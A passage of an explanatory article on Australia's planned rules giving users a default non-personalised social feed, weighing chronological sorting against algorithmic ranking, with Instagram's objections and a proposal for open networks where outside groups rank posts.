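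Many reports described the second option as a chronological feed. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that this option determines which accounts supply the posts but not their order. The government is still consulting on the detailed rules, and companies have 12 months to prepare. Campaigners had asked for more: a default chronological feed of accounts the user follows, with recommendations only for those who opt in, and pages for discovering new accounts that show what is broadly popular. Popularity also measures engagement, though it is the same for every user.

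Davidson objected that X and most other platforms already have a "Following" feed. But GeekRadar notes that an app can offer one and still return users to its recommendations every time they open it. A lasting default would spare people from having to switch feeds on every visit.

Even the word "recommender" was hard to define. Under the September draft, a service has a recommender feature if it can use any information associated with a user's account to select material and display it to the user. That information includes the list of accounts the user follows. Read literally, the definition therefore covers a plain feed of followed accounts as well as the personalised feed that the plain feed is supposed to replace.

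Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told Australian journalists in September that the app would be much less engaging and interesting without ranking algorithms, and that creators would find it harder to reach an audience. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*, links to a *Guardian* report in which Mosseri also warned that brands would overwhelm people's feeds. Meta has an interest in this argument because it earns more when people stay longer. In *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (2026), Hutchinson asks whether lower engagement would be bad, since people might just spend less time scrolling.

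Mosseri's warning about brands is harder to dismiss, because sorting by time is also a ranking rule, and it favours accounts that post often. Suppose someone follows ten friends who each post once a day and a shop that posts 20 times, with the 30 posts spread evenly over 15 hours. If they open the app at 9 p.m. and read the ten newest posts, about seven will be from the shop, and none will be from before 4 p.m. They will miss a friend's engagement announcement from that morning and most posts from relatives in distant time zones. If other shops notice that frequent posting works, they will post more too.

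The platform could show only one post per account on each visit, but its designers would then be putting variety ahead of recency. They could also keep their penalties for clickbait and falsehood. Either rule would again make the feed depend on someone's view of what people ought to see.

Sorting by time still has some advantages. Anyone can check whether a platform is following the rule, and the company can't quietly use it to favour a political party. It also suits flood warnings and football scores, which people need while they are new. But it doesn't protect people from a popular falsehood posted a minute ago, and it settles the dispute over the cartoons only by showing them to everyone who follows someone who posts them.

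The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, suggests that governments go beyond chronological feeds and encourage open networks, where the company that hosts posts need not also rank them. A church, a newspaper or a group of cartoonists could then run a feed based on its own idea of tolerance, and people could choose whom to trust. Users would have more than the two options in the Australian plan, and smaller groups could discuss and revise their rules more easily than a platform with a billion users. But a group could still rank false rumours about its neighbours first, so protecting those neighbours would still require rules that apply to every feed.
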